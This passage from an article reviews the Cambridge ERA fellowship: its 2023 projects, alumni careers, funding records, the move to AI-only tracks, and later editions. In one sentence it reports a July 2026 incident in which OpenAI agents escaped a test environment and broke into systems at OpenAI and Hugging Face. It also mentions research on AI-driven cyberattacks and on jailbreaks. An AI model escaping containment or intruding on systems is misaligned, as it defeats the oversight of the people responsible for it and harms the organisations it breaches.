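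| International Civil Aviation Organization | Shared standards that each state enforces itself | A new standard takes about two years; a treaty looked very hard to achieve |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Expert consensus, for about $6 million a year | No power to enforce; would compete for scarce safety experts |

They considered a panel like the IPCC the most promising first step. They thought the UN lacked the expertise to regulate AI directly but was good at building international norms and giving smaller countries a voice. Their eight recommendations followed a framework by Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. These included bringing the United States and China into a common process, monitoring the hardware used for training, and helping poorer countries take part. They also wanted developers to stop openly releasing frontier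 models until the world had agreed on how much risk to accept.

Many of these proposals need the cooperation of states that could refuse. One proposal is for the UN to coordinate fines and export controls, but governments would have to impose them. The paper acknowledges that countries with leading AI companies might not want to give up authority, but argues that most UN members have no stake in those companies and can put pressure on those countries. Such pressure may help to establish a norm, but it seems less likely to stop a government that believes it is in an AI race.

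The UN has since moved in roughly the direction they favoured. Its advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, among other things. Member states approved both in August 2025 and launched them the following month, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). The first dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel was due to present its first assessment there.

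The working paper probably deserves little credit for this, since Hausenloy and Dennis themselves cited earlier proposals for such a panel, including one from research groups at Oxford and Cambridge. They had also hoped the UN would do more and act sooner. Their most ambitious timetable called for the UN to produce a draft Universal Declaration on AI for its 2024 Summit of the Future, but the summit adopted a broader Global Digital Compact instead.

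In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* still described global coordination as limited and uneven. PassBlue's essay *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), published as the Geneva meeting opened, criticized the UN for concentrating on the demand for AI and neglecting the supply.

As with Mukobi's paper, ERA supported one author. It paid Dennis and arranged her mentor. The first author, Jason Hausenloy, worked at United Nations University. The paper's acknowledgements do not mention ERA, and ERA's research page lists the paper under Dennis's name alone.

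### Protests, cyberattacks and chips

Charlie Harrison studied earlier protest movements, especially the one against genetically modified crops, to learn whether protesters could slow down AI. After the fellowship, he was preparing three posts, including one on whether AI protests have a "crucial window" in which they can work. The comparison with crops is limited because shoppers could refuse modified food, and supermarkets noticed when they did, but it is harder to boycott a technology that companies build into so many other products.

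Iyngkarran Kumar worked on cyberattacks by advanced AI systems. He set out in general terms what a system would need to do to cause serious damage and looked for the points where it was most likely to get stuck. He suggested high-level precautions for AI companies and auditors.

Aris Richardson studied semiconductor supply chains and the international regulation of software, partly by interviewing experts. The project overlapped with the UN paper, since any plan to monitor AI through its hardware has to start with who makes the chips and where they go.

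Outside AI, a fellow called Ximena compared research on existential risk with research on ordinary disasters. They found that existential risk researchers focus mostly on the hazard, such as a pandemic or an eruption, while disaster researchers pay more attention to the people it would hit and why some are more vulnerable than others. Jack O'Doherty, another fellow, was studying American nuclear weapons strategy for a PhD at the University of Leicester. Trinity also mentions projects on climate tipping points and the global landscape of catastrophic biological risk.

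Much of this work is hard to find now. ERA's research page highlights nine works, and only the papers by Mukobi and Dennis are from 2023. The other seven are from 2024, when the programme covered only AI. Every 2023 fellow had to submit a final piece of work, so the other 29 presumably produced something, but the page doesn't show how much or how good it was.

### Where did they go?

Dennis's later career is the best documented. She became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and an affiliate of an AI governance programme at Oxford. There she continued to work on the subject of her summer project. She and Hadrien Pouget led *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper on how countries could build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers. She also co-wrote a GovAI report on how countries could share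 AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises that report.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* credits Dennis with leading the "International Report on AI Safety" while at GovAI. This is probably a garbled reference to her paper with Pouget, which was about such reports. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft, though further down, the same page still lists her at GovAI.

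The list is out of date in other places too. It puts Kumar at GovAI, but GovAI's *Team* page listed neither him nor Dennis as of November 2026. (It did list a Hanna Palya, which is also the name of one of ERA's 2023 biosecurity managers.) It puts Mukobi at the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025. In early 2024, Mukobi was a research fellow at RAND and about to start a PhD at Berkeley. Richardson also went to RAND, and ERA still lists Richardson there.

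These are good outcomes for people who were students or recent graduates in 2023, but it is difficult to know how much ERA contributed to them. Mukobi had already founded an AI safety group at Stanford. Dennis already had inside knowledge of the UN, although she had only recently moved into AI and called the fellowship a pivotal step. Kumar had spent two years of his degree reading about the dangers of AI, but he thought it highly likely that he would not have got his next job, at the Transformative Futures Institute, without ERA. This is the clearest claim of counterfactual impact from any 2023 fellow, and it concerns one job soon after the programme.

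Kumar and Dennis were among six alumni whose stories ERA published in October 2023. ERA warned that the six were not a representative sample. Not all of them were 2023 fellows. Sarah Weiler, who studied nuclear risk and then became a data scientist at the European Commission, had been a fellow at CERI.

Catherine Brewer, who studied the use of AI in state surveillance, seems to have been a fellow in 2022. A testimonial on ERA's alumni page that matches Brewer's is labelled 2022. These labels are not fully reliable, since ERA has credited a 2022 fellow with a remark that Trinity attributes to Ram Eirik Glomseth, a 2023 fellow. But Brewer joined after their first year at Oxford and was starting the final year of a three-year course by autumn 2023, which also suggests 2022. Brewer now works at Coefficient Giving, ERA's funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

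The remaining four stories are from 2023. Harrison was not sure he would stay in the field but said it now seemed a much more viable route. Ximena was finishing a master's degree and hoped to work on catastrophic climate risk.

### The evidence on careers

ERA has published only one estimate of how many of its alumni stayed in the field. In their theory of change, Shiralkar and her co-authors guessed that roughly 80% of earlier alumni were doing work relevant to existential risk, including community-building, and that roughly 60% were doing direct research. They based this on some personal contact and "rough googling". They made the estimate before the 2023 fellows had finished, so it doesn't cover that cohort.

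The figure is not very informative about the earlier ones either. Most of those alumni were still studying, and there is no explanation of when a student counted as doing relevant work or how people who could not be found were treated. By 2024, ERA had supported just over 60 people, which leaves about 30 from the first two summers. If ERA had found only 25 of those 30, and 20 of the 25 were doing relevant work, the figure for the whole group could be as low as 67%. People who leave a field are probably harder to find through its networks, so the figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

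The current alumni list can't show what the 2023 fellows as a group did next, because it names only 27 of the more than 200 people ERA says it has supported, and ERA chose them because they work on the risks of advanced AI. The list would leave out anyone who left for another career and any 2023 fellow who became a climate researcher, however successful.

In its theory of change, ERA mentioned stricter internal targets and promised details in a later post evaluating the programme's impact. By October 2023, ERA was saying only that it might publish its evaluation, and it does not appear to have done so. A commenter who works as an impact consultant ranked the theory of change in the top tenth of more than 20 they had worked on or assessed, and suggested that ERA share its evaluation framework and the indicators it used.

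Other programmes have similar gaps. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* presents a dataset of more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, but lists as open questions how many stay in the field and how many would have entered it anyway.

ERA was in a fairly good position to study the second question. It had interviewed 80 people for the 2023 round, 49 of whom did not become fellows, so it could have compared the later careers of people who narrowly got in with those of people who narrowly missed out. The result would have been rough, because the groups would have been small and ERA had rejected some candidates for being over-qualified. But it would have given ERA some idea of what similar people did without the fellowship, which counting its own alumni cannot do.

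## The move to AI alone and the editions since 2023

ERA had published no comparison of this kind when it narrowed the programme to AI in early 2024. It dropped the other four tracks, renamed the programme the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, and invited applications only for research on AI safety and governance. In a note at the end of the announcement, ERA said it wanted to concentrate on "an increasingly capable emerging technology". It suggested that people with other interests apply to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago.

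The 2024 edition ran for eight weeks, from 1 July to 23 August. ERA worked with three Cambridge research centres: CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Krueger AI Safety Lab in the engineering department. It suggested topics based on a report by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that describes four kinds of danger: malicious use, a race between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Fellows lived together at Emmanuel College and earned the equivalent of £34,125 a year, or £5,250 for the eight weeks, about 9% more than in 2023.

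### The 2024 grant

Open Philanthropy paid for this edition too, but the records disagree about how much.

| Record | Pounds | Dollars | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | £809,000 | $1,015,101 | 1.25 |
| Older Open Philanthropy page | £809,000 | $832,814 | 1.03 |
| Record updated in April 2025 | £611,738 | $767,585 | 1.25 |

The dollar figure on the older Open Philanthropy page is probably a mistake, because it implies a much lower exchange rate than the other two records. The updated figure, which Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* reproduces, uses the same rate as the original Good Ventures record. The listed grant therefore did fall in pounds, by £197,262, or 24%.

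Open Philanthropy revised the 2023 grant downwards in the same month. Both editions were over by then, so the reduction may have been a return of unspent money. The revised grants come to about £21,300 per fellow in 2023 and, if the 28 fellows on ERA's 2024 list were the whole cohort, £21,800 in 2024. The cost per fellow therefore changed little when the programme narrowed to AI.

### Was it a good idea to drop the other fields?

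Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows in 2023 and had left ERA by then, asked in a comment under the announcement why ERA was now excluding everything else. He wrote that AI had already been increasingly capable in 2023.

ERA gave two main reasons for focusing on AI alone. One was its location in Cambridge. The city had AI researchers, ERA shared an office there with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, and it could easily find mentors and managers. The other reason, which ERA called more crucial, was the success of its AI alumni. Four of the six people in its published alumni stories had continued to work on AI safety. ERA thought that someone early in their career could have more influence in AI than in well-established fields like nuclear security or climate change.

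Von Knebel replied that the Cambridge institutions had been there for years, so they didn't explain a change in 2024. If a good partner nearby was a reason to choose a subject, CSER was a reason to cover many risks. Gideon Futerman, the former climate manager, thought London might be a better home for an AI-only programme because so many people there worked on AI governance. Futerman saw bringing different fields together as Cambridge's particular strength.

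The 2023 events give Futerman some support, since most were not about AI and still drew fellows from several cause areas. But good attendance doesn't show that mixing fields improved anyone's research. And ERA already had an office in Cambridge, so it only had to decide how best to use it, not show that Cambridge was better than London for AI.

The alumni stories are much weaker evidence. When ERA published them, it wrote that they were not intended to prove its impact. If half of all alumni had gone on to work on AI and ERA had picked six at random, there would be about a one in three chance that four or more of them had worked on AI. ERA also counted only people who continued to work on AI safety, which favoured the AI tracks from the start.

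Von Knebel added that, as far as he remembered, the AI fellows had been significantly more senior on average, and some had several years of work experience. There were also more AI fellows. AI jobs had become more plentiful over the past year than jobs in nuclear security or climate change, although more people were now competing for them. He was proud of what his fellows had done and thought that helping some of them find work may have been the most useful thing he did at ERA, but he didn't think it justified dropping the other tracks.

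Futerman pointed out that there was little evidence about the climate fellows. There had been only seven, five of them in 2023, and only about three of those five had been available for work for more than three months since the fellowship. He also mentioned one non-AI cause area from 2022 in which 75% of the fellows now had jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI, about the same rate as among that year's AI fellows. The whole 2022 cohort had only about 24 fellows, so 75% of one area was probably three people out of four. The figure supports both sides, because it shows that people did not need an AI track to get into AI, but most of the openings do seem to have been in AI.

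Futerman thought these openings were the best argument for the change. Junior people could find work on existential risk from AI much more easily than on some of the other risks. He mostly accepted this as a reason to specialise, but was less sure that it meant a greater counterfactual impact. Some AI fellows might have found the same jobs without ERA, as he knew a few rejected applicants had, or might have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone almost as good. Fellows in other areas often had less background in existential risk, so ERA might have changed their careers more, though less predictably. On balance he thought the argument supported the switch, but he was far from certain.

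ERA could have used its own records to test von Knebel's explanation by comparing AI and non-AI fellows with similar experience, but it has not published such a comparison. Nobody in the discussion disputed that AI had more openings, and ERA was reasonable to follow them. However, its alumni record did not show that AI fellows benefited more from the programme.

The popularity of the AI tracks among the 2023 applicants and the terms of ERA's funding were also possible reasons, but neither was mentioned. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant covered existential risks in general, while its 2024 grant was specifically for reducing risks from advanced AI. The records don't show whether ERA or the foundation first suggested the narrower purpose.

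Von Knebel also asked whether ERA would write a new theory of change, but ERA did not answer. By 2025, ERA had adopted a new mission of reducing the probability of catastrophes caused by AI. More recently, it has justified the programme on grounds of urgency. In *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, Reuben (2026) cited an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ERA thought the next two to three years could be critical.

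### Two editions a year

ERA kept the fellowship at eight weeks in 2025, then added a winter edition in 2026 and lengthened the programme to ten weeks that summer. The next edition starts in January 2027, and applications have closed.

| Edition | Dates | Weeks | Fellows | Pay | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1 July–23 August | 8 | 28 | £5,250 | Free |
| Summer 2025 | 29 June–24 August | 8 | No list found | Amount not advertised | Expenses paid |
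| Winter 2026 | 2 February–27 March | 8 | 26 | £5,250 | Free |
| Summer 2026 | 6 July–11 September | 10 | 24 | £6,563 | Free |
| Winter 2027 | 18 January–26 March | 10 | 30–35 planned | £10,000 | Not provided |

The cohort sizes are counts of the names on ERA's *Our Fellows* (which matches the 2024 cohort), *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. The pay for both 2026 editions is a share of the same £34,125 a year that ERA offered in 2024, according to Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)* and Opportunities for Youth's *Cambridge ERA:AI Research Fellowship 2026 in the UK* (2026).

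A rough guess puts the 2025 cohort at about 30 people. ERA had supported just over 60 people before the 2024 edition, which added 28, and in September 2025 ERA's *Join the Team* gave a total of more than 120. That total also includes people who took part in ERA's conferences, so the cohort may have been smaller.

Each 2026 edition was smaller than the 2023 cohort, but together they had 50 fellows. Funding had also grown. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records a grant of £1,876,458, about three times the revised 2024 grant, for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance.

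Fellows in winter 2027 will receive £10,000, which is about £344 a week (roughly £1,490 a month) more than in summer 2026, but they will have to pay their own rent. Anyone who finds a room for less than the increase will be better off, provided a landlord will accept a tenant for ten weeks. ERA took housing costs into account when it set the stipend and offers advice on renting. In August 2026, ERA still promised on its home page to cover lodging. ERA will also no longer house the fellows together, which may be a loss, given how much the 2023 fellows valued one another's company.

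### Between engineering and policy

The programme now has three tracks instead of six. Technical AI safety and AI governance remain from 2023, and the new track is technical AI governance. ERA's *About the Fellowship* defines this as the study of how the technical side of AI can make governance "more informed, precise and enforceable". A law that applies only to very powerful models, for example, is hard to enforce if a regulator can't measure how powerful a model is or check how much computing power a company used to train it. Researchers in this field develop ways to audit AI systems, monitor them in use and verify companies' claims about them.

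ERA advertised this as a separate focus area for summer 2025, but had already used the category for its 2024 fellows:

| Track | Summer 2024 | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Technical AI governance | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| AI governance | 9 | 7 | 9 |

One project from summer 2026 shows why this work needs both kinds of expertise. Joshua Obayomi, an undergraduate at the University of Warwick, studied whether reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, makes it cheaper to spread training across many sites. If it does, inspectors who watch only the largest data centres could miss some training. Answering the question takes engineering knowledge, and the answer matters to anyone drafting an international agreement.

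ERA uses the category loosely, though. In 2024 the category included a study of whether different ways of bypassing a chatbot's safeguards exploit the same mechanisms, which could as easily have counted as technical safety. In summer 2026 it included recommendations on British labour policy.

### Biosecurity returns

ERA brought back one of the four dropped fields, biosecurity, in a narrower form. *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* invited applications by 5 November 2025 for a separate eight-week programme with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, a group of researchers who study risks from biotechnology. Fellows would look for ways to reduce extreme biological threats, natural and engineered, as AI became more capable. ERA's hiring document suggested projects such as testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, or building safeguards into AI tools for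 designing biological molecules.

According to *AIxBiosecurity Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, participants would get £5,250 and housing, the same as fellows in the main programme. ERA advertised a second round for summer 2026, which ran for ten weeks alongside the main fellowship. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026) lists the same rate of pay. Climate change and nuclear security have not had their own tracks since 2023. ERA's return to biosecurity suggests it still saw value in combining fields, as Futerman had argued, but only where one of them was AI.

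### The fellowship now and in 2023

ERA has kept much of the basic format, including the split between mentor and manager, the symposium and the written final work. It still pays for travel, visas and meals during working hours. It reported more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops in 2025, so the programme of events has not shrunk.

Of the 12 mentors listed for 2023, only Alan Chan is among the 16 in ERA's *2024 Mentors*. The new mentors included two law professors and Robert Thomas, a retired American vice admiral.

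ERA also seems to have worked on two weak points of the 2023 fellowship, the networking and the managers' lack of seniority. It has since held an AI policy event at the House of Lords and a networking event with RAND. The seven managers ERA now lists for the AI fellowship include a former founding technical chief of a cybersecurity insurance start-up and a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as well as two recent fellows. With 30 to 35 fellows, each manager would have four or five, the same as in 2023.

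Applicants now go through two interviews instead of one, and ERA contacts their references. It invites about 20% of them to the first interview, compared with 13% of applications in 2023. ERA again estimates that the written form takes about two hours, the figure it called unrealistic in 2023. It has not published new figures showing that the form is now quicker.

The fellowship has also become less of a student programme. ERA expected the 2024 edition to be most useful to students and people early in their careers, but now recommends the programme to researchers at any stage and to professionals in other fields. At least five of the 28 fellows in 2024 were undergraduates, while only one of the 26 in winter 2026 clearly was. The winter cohort included a doctor, a financial services lawyer and a former adviser to Malaysia's economy minister. The season probably explains part of the drop in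 undergraduates, because students have to interrupt their studies to spend February and March in Cambridge. In summer 2026, at least three of the 24 fellows were undergraduates.

ERA now offers its top fellows full-time, funded positions through its Research Scholars programme. These last six months or more, compared with ten weeks for the fellowship. In 2024 ERA had promised only extra financial help with career changes in special cases. It does not say how many scholars it will take or what it will pay them.
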